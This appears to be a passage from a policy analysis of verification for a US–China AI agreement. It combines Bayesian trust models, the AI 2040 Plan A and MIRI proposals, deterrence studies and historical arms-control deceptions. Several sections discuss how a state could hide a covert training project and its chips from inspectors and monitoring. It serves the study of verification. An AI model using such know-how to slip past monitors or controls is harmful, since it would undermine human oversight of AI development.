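Some of these quantities have rough equivalents in AI. Researchers can estimate exposure lags from past cases, and a compute threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP could serve as a significant quantity if Washington and Beijing both accepted it. Conversion time has no agreed counterpart. For plutonium it depends mostly on chemistry and metalworking, which are much the same everywhere and change slowly. For AI it would depend on the quality of a state's algorithms, how many chips it had and what its rival was doing in the meantime, and it would probably get shorter every year. A paper on international security from OpenAI describes substantial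 uncertainty about both AI progress and its geopolitical impact, and compares the present with the early Cold War, when governments and scholars needed decades to work out how new weapons affected security. Washington and Beijing would need at least a rough shared estimate of D as the basis for a deadline like the IAEA's.

### What a rival learns from months without contradiction

Even without a deadline, a rival can learn something from time passing. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a state's January notification was true. If the notification was false, there is an 80% chance that this will ever come out, and when such things do come out they take six months on average, with exposure equally likely in each month that the secret has lasted. The chance that a false notification is still unexposed after t months is then

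0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/6).

Call this q. If nothing has contradicted the notification by then, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the rival's trust as

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3q).

The table shows the result, along with two less favourable cases.

| Months without contradiction | Trust in the example | If the average lag is 18 months | If half of false notifications never come out |
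|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Forever | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Trust can't pass 0.92 in the example, because one false notification in five is never exposed, so a notification may be false however long it goes without being exposed. A longer lag slows the rise in trust but doesn't change the ceiling, which depends only on the starting level of trust and the share of false notifications that are never exposed. In the long run, a protected channel for whistleblowers that reveals secrets nobody would otherwise have learned is therefore worth more than faster publication of facts that would have come out anyway.

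Whether trust of 0.88 is enough depends on the stakes. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state cooperates only if its trust exceeds a threshold, which depends on what it would gain from an honest partner and lose to a dishonest one. If the rival gains 1 from restraint when the other side is honest and loses 9 when the other side is cheating, it needs trust of at least 0.9, which it reaches in the example after about 16 months. If it would lose 19, it needs trust of at least 0.95, which it never reaches. Governments that regard a lead in AI as decisive are in something like the second position.

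Evidence about many notifications can raise the ceiling. If a dishonest state would have sent two false notifications, each with an independent 80% chance of being exposed, the ceiling rises to 0.98. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since the same loyal staff and security rules would protect both secrets, and a dishonest state might send only one false notification.

### The most recent months

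The figure of 0.88 applies to what the state did last January. A false notification has about a 12% chance of being exposed within a month, so a month without exposure raises trust in a month-old notification only from 0.70 to 0.73. Last year's honesty is only weak evidence about this year's, for the reasons Sobel gave. The stakes also change, so a government that had no reason to hide a training run in January may have a reason to hide one in December.

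Average lags make this unchecked period look safer than it is. If D is 12 months and R is three, an average lag of six months seems to pass the timeliness test with three months to spare. But individual lags vary and some secrets never come out, so the chance that a false notification comes out within the nine months available is only 62%. The chance is 78% if D is 24 months and 31% if D is six. A longer deadline can't make a rival 90% sure of hearing in time, because in this example a fifth of all deceit stays secret forever.

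The American lead over China in AI is also about six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The security company Recorded Future estimated a gap of three to six months in 2025. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. These estimates rest mainly on publicly available models, so the true gap could be wider or narrower once unreleased models are counted. If the estimates are about right, China could secretly catch up, or the United States could double its lead, in a single six-month period without checks.

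That would alarm either government, but it might not be decisive. The United States has been several months ahead for years and hasn't been able to dictate terms to China, which suggests that D is well over seven months at the recent pace of progress.

AI progress may speed up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Scher and colleagues think automated research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If AI progress became three times faster, six unchecked months would allow as much progress as 18 months do now. Exposure and response might speed up a little, since AI can help analysts search for evidence, but whistleblowers would still need time to decide and governments would still need time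 to argue. A lag short enough to reassure a rival in 2026 could therefore easily be too long in 2029.

### How far a hidden project would get

The most detailed estimates of D come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a call to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal at the end of the 2020s that lets each check the other's compliance. They trace existing chips through their manufacturers' sales records, send all new chips to licensed data centres, and let each other's inspectors in. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says they would be expected to find 98.5% of existing chips.

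The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China hides its chips competently and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. In the version of the scenario where China tries this, the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so the hidden project has about a two-hundredth as much compute as the rest of the world's AI research and development.

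A reader calculated from the scenario that such a project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would take more than ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one. One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project would have very little. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that a state with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

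If D really is more than ten years, exposure can come several years late and still pass the timeliness test. That is the best argument for relying on late confirmation, but it works only because inspectors have already found nearly all the chips. Under an agreement that requires only notifications, a state could hide a run that used a large share of its compute, and D might be a year or two. The US–China incident channel does not account for chips at all.

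In a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, the authors estimate a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough. They also expect that by 2040 both governments would be very confident that no such project existed, thanks to reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects commercial secrets. One author thought there was about a two-thirds chance of such lie detectors in a world like the scenario's. The authors think the other side would very likely detect a project of that size even without these tools, but they are less sure. The claim that a hidden project would be slow is therefore better supported than the claim that someone would find it.

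Better algorithms could undermine both claims. The plan requires AI companies to publish their research, so a hidden project could use most new ideas too. To limit this, the plan lets AI improve mainly through additional chips, which a hidden project can't get from published research, and tries to slow the search for better algorithms. If somebody found a much more efficient way to train models, 500,000 chips might be plenty. The deal's starting date also matters. The scenario has it begin about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and a hidden project that started later, with more capable AI researchers already running on its chips, would be much more dangerous.

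### MIRI's case for detection and enforcement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, has proposed a stricter deal. Its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². In a later post replying to the objection that China would cheat, a MIRI staff member guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stressed that nobody knows. The number should fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

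Even the low figure, ten thousand H100s, would break the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In a year they could perform about 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's notification threshold. Exposure would realistically take longer than three days, so MIRI's case has to depend on how far a run of that size is from superintelligence, rather than on catching a forbidden run before it ends. That distance depends on how good the hidden project's algorithms are.

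Monitoring chips does little to stop research on algorithms. The MIRI post cites early findings that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so it proposes monitoring researchers as well. The author guessed that algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, and inspectors could keep track of 500 people. Monitoring researchers only works while humans do most of the research. The author conceded that verification would be harder once AI systems could do it, and gave that as a main reason to make an agreement soon.

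The argument also depends on enforcement. In MIRI's view, leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would demand whatever inspections they needed, and would respond to a violation with measures ranging from sanctions to destroying data centres. The post distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which stops a project from succeeding. Once a state has decided to cheat, only denial protects a rival, and the rival must find the project in time to stop it.

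To estimate how long a cheater would need to reach a dangerous capability, the post considers letting an international authority run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a cheater might have. If the shadow project needed eight years, inspectors would know roughly how late their confirmation could come. This would be the closest thing to a measured conversion time for AI. The author had mixed feelings about the idea because the authority would be building some of what the agreement is meant to prevent.

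Chip smuggling suggests that a lot of compute can go unseen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China and is more than MIRI's highest guess for what would stay hidden. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggling has left no public evidence. The smuggled chips wouldn't necessarily stay hidden under a deal, since many may sit in large data centres that China would declare. But a large part of the trade got past American officials who were trying to stop it.

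### Would a frightened government still cheat?

MIRI assumes that governments frightened enough to sign a strict agreement would also want to enforce it. A participant in the online discussion of Plan A went further, arguing that neither Washington nor Beijing would then want a secret project, because both would be afraid of what it might build. Another participant replied that a state gains by defecting no matter how frightened it is.

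Suppose two governments cap AI capability at the point where a slightly more capable system would bring each of them 5 in economic benefit and 5 in added risk. Neither would benefit if both went further. But a government that went further alone would also gain, say, 3 in power over its rival, so it would benefit overall. If both governments become twice as afraid, they will agree on a lower cap, where the benefits and risks of the next step are equal again. Going further alone would still bring the extra 3 in power, so their greater fear doesn't make them keep the agreement.

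The argument is sound for small violations and weaker for large ones. The further a government goes past the cap, the more risk it takes on, and at some point the risk outweighs any advantage over its rival, so fear does limit how far a state would cheat. That helps with reassurance, because a small violation takes longer to become decisive. But small violations are also the hardest to expose, and they can add up. Another commenter on Plan A expected cheating to take this form, in quiet, deniable steps that are each too small to provoke retaliation. They pointed out that the plan gives precise targets for checking compute (99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of it) but none for how much forbidden research a state could conceal in the traffic inspectors monitor.

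The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour. The objector accepted this but noted that honour and things like transparency, rather than fear, would then be holding the treaty together. The plan offers a better reply, which is that the hidden project would be too slow to be worth starting and that, with less than a 10% chance of success, a state would do better to comply.

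A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disputed that conclusion, arguing that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing the deal and running a secret project even if the project failed. This is a stronger reason to expect China to sign than to expect it to cheat, because China would get the slowdown just by signing. The secret project would add only its own small chance of success, and China would have to weigh that against the chance that the United States finds out and the whole deal collapses, ending the slowdown.

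### Gestures that work without waiting

A state can also reassure its rival before secrets have had time to come out. Kydd's theory centres on costly signals, gestures that an honest state is willing to make but a dishonest one would hesitate over. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions that a Soviet leader bent on expansion would have avoided. They included a cut of 500,000 troops, announced in December 1988.

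Suppose an honest state would make some gesture that requires a sacrifice with probability 0.8, and a dishonest one with probability 0.2. A rival whose trust starts at 0.7 would raise it to 0.90 as soon as it saw the gesture. In the earlier example, reaching that level would have taken almost 17 months without contradiction. Unlike old notifications, the gesture is also evidence of the state's current intentions.

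Plan A includes a gesture of this kind, which is to put new data centres in places such as Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down. A government that intended to break the deal would be reluctant to put its chips there. This also lengthens D, because a state that defected would lose much of the compute it needed to exploit its advantage.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argued that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. They found this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. In AI, an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is computing may also learn how the model works, and a rival could use a list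 of data centres to choose targets.

Delay makes part of this trade-off easier. If Chinese companies reach the American level about seven months later, a year-old American training record reveals few useful methods. A government that would never open its records immediately might therefore agree to open them after a year. This would leave a year unchecked, which is acceptable if D is ten years but probably not if D is 18 months. Delay does little to protect the locations of data centres, which stay sensitive for much longer.

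Technology might further reduce a rival's need for late evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the aim as a system that would let one party check claims about another's training runs, safety tests and computing resources without compromising security or proprietary information. Astral Codex Ten estimates that monitoring equipment good enough for Plan A's data centres would take one or two years to get ready. With that equipment, a rival could check what declared chips were doing in the current month and would need late evidence only for undeclared chips.

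## Experiments and field studies on delayed punishment

A state that hides a training run benefits immediately and is punished later, if at all. The same is true of drivers who speed and executives who falsify accounts, and researchers have measured how these groups respond to late punishment. Governments are much harder to study this way, so any conclusion about them is an extrapolation.

Criminologists distinguish the certainty of a punishment (how likely it is), its severity (how harsh it is) and its speed, or celerity (how soon after the offence it comes). In the model of concealment, these correspond to the probability of exposure p, the penalty S and the exposure lag L. Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that prompt punishment is more useful because it ties the crime to its consequence in people's minds. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed economists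 and criminologists who had published on crime. About 72% thought speed played at least a minor role in deterrence, but 57% said that evidence was scarce or that they knew of none.

### Students and speeding drivers

Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, questioned 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending, but its speed did not. Certainty was a much more robust deterrent than severity, and consequences outside the law seemed to deter at least as well as legal ones. The students were answering a questionnaire, however, and people may react differently to a real delay.

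In *Time and Punishment*, Nagin and Pogarsky (2004) later separated two reasons why a distant punishment might fail to deter. Some people think about the future but give it little weight, while others act without considering it. In survey data on 6,504 American adolescents, giving the future little weight was the better predictor of property crime, while only poor impulse control predicted violence. Hiding a training run takes planning, so giving the future little weight is probably the more relevant reason for governments.

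The best field evidence comes from speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. In the system's first year, missing approvals and then a staff shortage delayed many tickets by one to three months. Dušek and Traxler studied 14,250 tickets from that period. They then had the town's software randomize the order in which staff processed another 11,250, so some drivers got a ticket within four days and others waited longer, typically two to four weeks. The cameras recorded every passing car, so the researchers could compare each car's speed before and after its ticket.

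After a ticket, cars were 34–44% less likely to speed, and the effect lasted. Dušek and Traxler found no reliable difference between prompt and late tickets, although the experts in their survey had predicted one. They attribute this to drivers learning from any ticket, prompt or late, that the cameras work. In *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2022), they had already found that receiving a ticket changed behaviour much more than a higher fine did.

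Delay could still be harmful in an AI agreement. A speeding driver's gain ends with the journey, so a late ticket only postpones the fine. At the 2% monthly discount rate used earlier, a three-month wait reduces the fine's present value by about 6%, a difference that would be hard to detect in any data. But a state that hides a training run keeps gaining as long as the run stays secret, which was the main reason longer lags favoured concealment in the model. The study also followed drivers who had already received a ticket, whereas an AI agreement has to deter the first offence.

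Delay did matter in other ways in Říčany. Drivers whose tickets went out after four weeks or more were 7–9% less likely to pay on time, perhaps because a late ticket made the authority look disorganised and unlikely to chase the money. A government that takes a year to react to an exposed violation may give the same impression. Drivers also slowed down only once the ticket arrived, so they kept speeding during the delay.

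Other field evidence is harder to interpret, because reforms that speed up punishment tend to change other things too. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave people on probation an immediate and predictable penalty, typically several days in jail, for every detected violation. Early results were encouraging, but Dušek and Traxler note that later trials failed to replicate them. The programme also changed the certainty and severity of punishment as well as its speed. In the United States, laws that suspend a drunk driver's licence before conviction have reduced alcohol-related fatal crashes by about 5%, while suspension after conviction has had no discernible effect. Suspension before conviction is faster, but also more certain, because it doesn't depend on a court. In Denmark, young offenders reoffended more after a change that shortened the wait between charge and imprisonment, though age and time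 in custody may explain part of that.

### A cheating game with delayed penalties

Laboratory experiments can vary the timing of a penalty while holding everything else constant. In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) had 296 people guess which of 32 cards had come up. A correct guess paid 10 units and a wrong one paid 4. At four points in the game, players could cheat by looking at the card first, with a 25% chance that an investigation would catch them. Players who were caught paid a fine of 10 units and sat out a round. Cheating still earned more on average, about 6.5 units against 4.2, so deterrence had to come from something other than expected earnings.

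| When players learned whether the investigation had caught them | When the penalty came | Share of opportunities in which players cheated |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Straight after the news | 38.2% |
| At once | After a further two rounds | 53.2% |
| Two rounds later | Straight after the news | 50.4% |
| Two rounds later | After a further two rounds | 37.5% |

Delaying either the news or the penalty was associated with more cheating, but delaying both brought cheating back down. Buckenmaier and colleagues attribute that drop to the dread of waiting in uncertainty. Dread can't be the whole explanation, because players in the third group waited just as long for the news and cheated about half the time. With only 66 to 85 players in each group, some of the pattern may be due to chance. Dread may still have some effect, since Buckenmaier and colleagues cite an experiment by Kogler and colleagues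 (2016) in which people complied better with tax rules when they had to wait for an audit result.

The third row is probably the closest to a concealed AI event. A government doesn't know whether its secret will come out, but if it does, the rival can respond soon afterwards. If so, the experiment is evidence against relying on late exposure, but only mild evidence, because the delays lasted minutes and the players were risking a few dollars.

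Experiments on false messages are more relevant to notifications, although they don't test delay. *Punishing liars* describes a repeated trust game in which a jury could penalize deceivers. With the jury, players deceived each other less from the beginning, and the penalties worked better when players also knew how other members of the group had behaved. This information helped players build reputations, which took time.

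### What companies lose when misreporting surfaces

Falsified company accounts are a closer parallel, because the deceit can go on for years and a false financial report is much like a false notification. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined all 585 cases in which the US authorities took action over misreporting between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value on news of the case.

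The total loss was $152.5 billion. About 24.5% of it only corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated. Fines and lawsuits accounted for 8.8%. Karpoff and colleagues attributed the remaining 66.6% to reputation, meaning that investors expected customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms. They calculated this share by subtracting the other two from the total, so it also includes losses such as the time managers spent on the investigation.

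For every dollar of false value, a company lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from damage to its reputation. Losing the first dollar is only restoration in Iklé's sense, and he doubted that states would ever impose a further penalty. Investors imposed one quickly and without coordination. Share prices fell by an average of 25% on the day of the first bad news, while the official proceedings took more than four years.

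Shares in companies that disclosed accounting irregularities themselves fell by 25.5% on the day of the disclosure, so investors apparently didn't reward them for coming forward. Some of these companies may have confessed only because they were about to be exposed. Even so, states that want to encourage late admissions probably need to promise a milder reaction in advance, rather than assume one will follow.

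Large losses to a company don't always deter fraud, because the people who falsify its accounts may own little of it. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results can gain from a fraud that costs shareholders far more when it is discovered.

### How much fraud stays hidden

The companies in that study had all been found out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many fraudulent companies go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists.

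Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that had begun before the scandal, and made two assumptions. The first was that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. Eight measures of misconduct for 1998–2000 supported this. The second was that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients. The share of frauds that come out in normal times is then

(rate of exposed fraud at other companies) / (rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients).

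If fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, for example, the normal detection rate would be one third. Their best estimate from the real data is also one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%. Estimates for different kinds of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%. The true rates are probably lower, since the new auditors must have missed some frauds and other companies also came under more scrutiny after Enron. But some of the frauds counted as hidden may have come out years later.

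With a detection rate of one third, the penalties Karpoff and colleagues measured are barely large enough to make misreporting unprofitable on average. If a company that was never caught kept all of each false dollar, misreporting would be profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure was below about 25%. Many executives seem to think the risk is worth taking. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit alleged securities fraud in an average year.

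If only a third of false notifications were eventually exposed, instead of the 80% assumed earlier, the longest lag that deters would fall from 14 months to about six. A rival's trust could reach at most 0.78, down from 0.92, however long it waited. It is hard to say whether AI secrets are more likely to stay hidden than accounting frauds. Foreign intelligence services look for them, and a large training run involves many people. But no outside auditor examines a government's notifications every year, and some AI events leave few records outside the developer.

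### From companies to governments

No court can fine a government for a false notification. Fines and lawsuits made up less than a tenth of what companies lost, but courts and regulators also help to establish what happened. In more than half of the cases where Karpoff and colleagues could identify the first bad news, it was the company's own disclosure of accounting irregularities. Listed companies have auditors and legal duties that push them to disclose, while a government can simply deny the story. The lack of a court therefore matters mainly because it makes punishment less certain, and certainty was the strongest deterrent in the surveys.

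Political leaders are in much the same position as the manager with the bonus. Suppose a secret has an 80% chance of ever coming out, and takes 18 months on average when it does. A leader with one year left in office faces only a 39% chance of exposure during that year, and the successor has to deal with any later exposure. A longer lag directly lowers such a leader's chance of punishment, so the finding that Czech drivers responded equally to late tickets gives little reassurance that late exposure would deter leaders. Because an American president's term has a fixed end and a Chinese leader's doesn't, exposure after the same lag could deter Beijing more than Washington.

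The rival may also prefer to overlook the breach, as Iklé feared. An investor who sells shares in a dishonest company protects their own money, whereas a government usually has to give something up to punish. Even investors overlook some offences. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, found that companies caught paying bribes abroad suffered a negligible loss of reputation, and that on average the bribes didn't lose them money even after the penalties. The loss of reputation was probably small because the bribes hadn't deceived the companies' own investors and customers. Roberts saw the same indifference among countries that a treaty violation didn't threaten.

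Discovering an offence late doesn't always soften the reaction to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people judging someone else's offence support longer sentences and larger fines the longer the offender has gone unpunished, even if the delay wasn't the offender's fault. But unlike governments, these people face no consequences for being severe.

In Říčany, nobody had to decide case by case whether to punish a speeding driver. States could similarly agree in advance on a modest response to any exposed breach, such as a right to inspect the data centre involved. A response that both sides had already accepted would be harder to trade away when the evidence finally arrived. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda for the US–China talks includes the question of what should follow a failure to report.

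## Arms control declarations that were tested years later

Governments have made false declarations about their weapons for decades, and some of the falsehoods have since been discovered. Five cases show how long discovery took and the consequences for the state that made the declaration. Most involve an inventory required by a treaty, which is more demanding than a notification of a single event, but either way the other side has to decide whether to believe it.

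### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory before 1986, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019). When it ratified the treaty, the Soviet Union declared that it had no biological weapons. From 1987 the parties exchanged annual reports on their biological research, and the Soviet reports mentioned only defensive work.

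The declarations were false from the start. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its offensive programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme came to include 40–50 facilities, some built to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving an order.

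An anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 gave outsiders their first strong hint. The first reports emerged that October, and Washington and Moscow disputed the cause until the 1990s, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but local pathologists had saved autopsy samples. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that international experts later examined the samples and disproved the official account. The damage was in the victims' chests, which meant they had inhaled the spores.

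Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989, 175 months after the treaty came into force. One such defection in 175 months suggests a monthly chance of about 0.6%, far below the 5% needed for deterrence in the earlier example. This estimate rests on a single observation from a police state, so the true chance could have been several times higher or lower. The Soviet authorities also worked hard to keep the chance of defection low. They classified the programme more strictly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. At one virus institute with 4,200 staff, only about 30 were cleared to know about the offensive work.

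The Soviet Union didn't confess after Pasechnik defected. Internal Soviet papers published by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that officials argued over what to admit. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

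The American and British ambassadors protested privately on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions over the next 14 months when senior officials of the two countries pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. The two governments kept the matter quiet, partly to avoid weakening him further. Iklé had predicted this kind of reluctance.

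Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, publicly admitted the programme in 1992, nearly 17 years after the treaty came into force. Russia agreed that September to open its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. In 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Russia has never given a full account of the old programme in the treaty's annual exchanges. It lost some credibility, but neither it nor the Soviet Union faced sanctions for the deceit.

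### Iraq before and after 1991

As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1980s, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had declared its civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA. It did not declare a secret weapons programme, part of which operated in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when it had been running for about a decade. If Iraq had not started that war by invading Kuwait, it might have finished a bomb before anyone could prove what it was doing.

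After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up all its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared only some of its missiles and chemical weapons and did not declare its nuclear and biological programmes, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated after the 2003 invasion. When inspections were more thorough than Saddam Hussein had expected, he ordered the secret destruction of many undeclared weapons in July 1991.

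Iraq told the UN's inspectors (UNSCOM) about this destruction only in March 1992, and it falsified the figures. To hide that it was making its own engines, it said it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83. According to the inspectors' report in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), this discovery forced them to re-examine everything else Iraq claimed to have destroyed.

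By early 1995 UNSCOM had enough evidence to confront Iraq about biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, and it repeated the denial on 4 August in what it called a full and final disclosure. Three days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. On 17 August Iraq admitted having filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August an Iraqi general sent the inspectors to Kamel's farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house.

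Iraq admitted to its biological programme five weeks before Kamel left, and to the filled weapons five days before UNSCOM's chairman interviewed him in Amman on 22 August, the date given in UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). These dates suggest that Kamel did not expose the programme, though he often gets the credit. Iraqi officials didn't know how much he would reveal, so they gave their own account first and blamed him for the concealment. According to the inspectors' follow-up report in December (United Nations, 1995), the new information mostly confirmed what they had believed for some time. The main admissions came four years and four months after the Security Council's order.

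Honesty at that point brought Iraq little relief. Within two weeks, *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995), in the oil newsletter MEES, reported that an end to the oil embargo had become less likely. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the leadership as trapped, because both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted.

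The most serious consequence came eight years later. Iraq no longer had chemical or biological weapons when the United States invaded in March 2003, according to Iraq Survey Group findings that RFE/RL reported in 2004, so its denials were broadly true. But Saddam had lied about such weapons before, and the CIA assumed that he was still lying, according to Time's summary of the agency's review. Iraq had little evidence to prove otherwise because it had destroyed its weapons in secret and kept poor records. Disbelief wasn't the only cause of the war, but the damage to Iraq's credibility lasted much longer than the near future that Sartori's theory covers.

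### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990.

Inspectors took samples at the plant, and within months these contradicted the declaration. The IAEA found that the declared plutonium and the waste left over from processing it did not match. The samples also revealed when the processing had happened. Plutonium normally contains a little of the isotope plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Processing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

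e^(0.048t) − 1,

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had processed fuel only once, all the samples should have given the same date. They showed several campaigns, according to a history of the agency hosted by the United Nations.

The IAEA could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) estimated from inspection results and intelligence that North Korea might have separated 6–13 kg, or 60 to 130 times what it had declared. Sampling the spent fuel in the reactor could have narrowed the range by showing whether operators had replaced an earlier load. But in May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting inspectors sample it properly, and the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, warned that it might soon be impossible to find out what had happened to the plutonium,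 according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994).

This was by far the fastest exposure of the five, but it didn't stop North Korea from getting the bomb. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in early 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The crisis ended in October 1994 with a deal that froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2008, sixteen years after its first declaration, it declared about 31 kg of plutonium, still well below American estimates, according to Global Security Newswire.

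### South Africa and declarations that were true

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, without mentioning that some of it had been in bombs. The treaty didn't require it to report past weapons. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993 and invited inspectors to visit any site they wanted.

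The programme's designers had destroyed many of their documents, but the enrichment plant's operating records survived. Inspectors used them to reconstruct how much enriched uranium the plant should have produced and compared that amount with what South Africa had declared. An enrichment plant's accounts never balance exactly, so the inspectors couldn't prove that nothing was missing. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

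South Africa lost almost nothing by making the disclosure, and the inspections gave other governments good reason to believe it. It was easier to believe because the old government was about to hand over power, and so had little to gain from keeping a hidden bomb, and because inspectors had free access for as long as they needed. A government that wants others to believe a true notification about AI could copy the access and the record-keeping, but not the political situation.

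An earlier American declaration shows that a true statement can fail to convince. In 1969 the United States announced that it would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks in front of the American and foreign press. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured some of the former facilities, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued.

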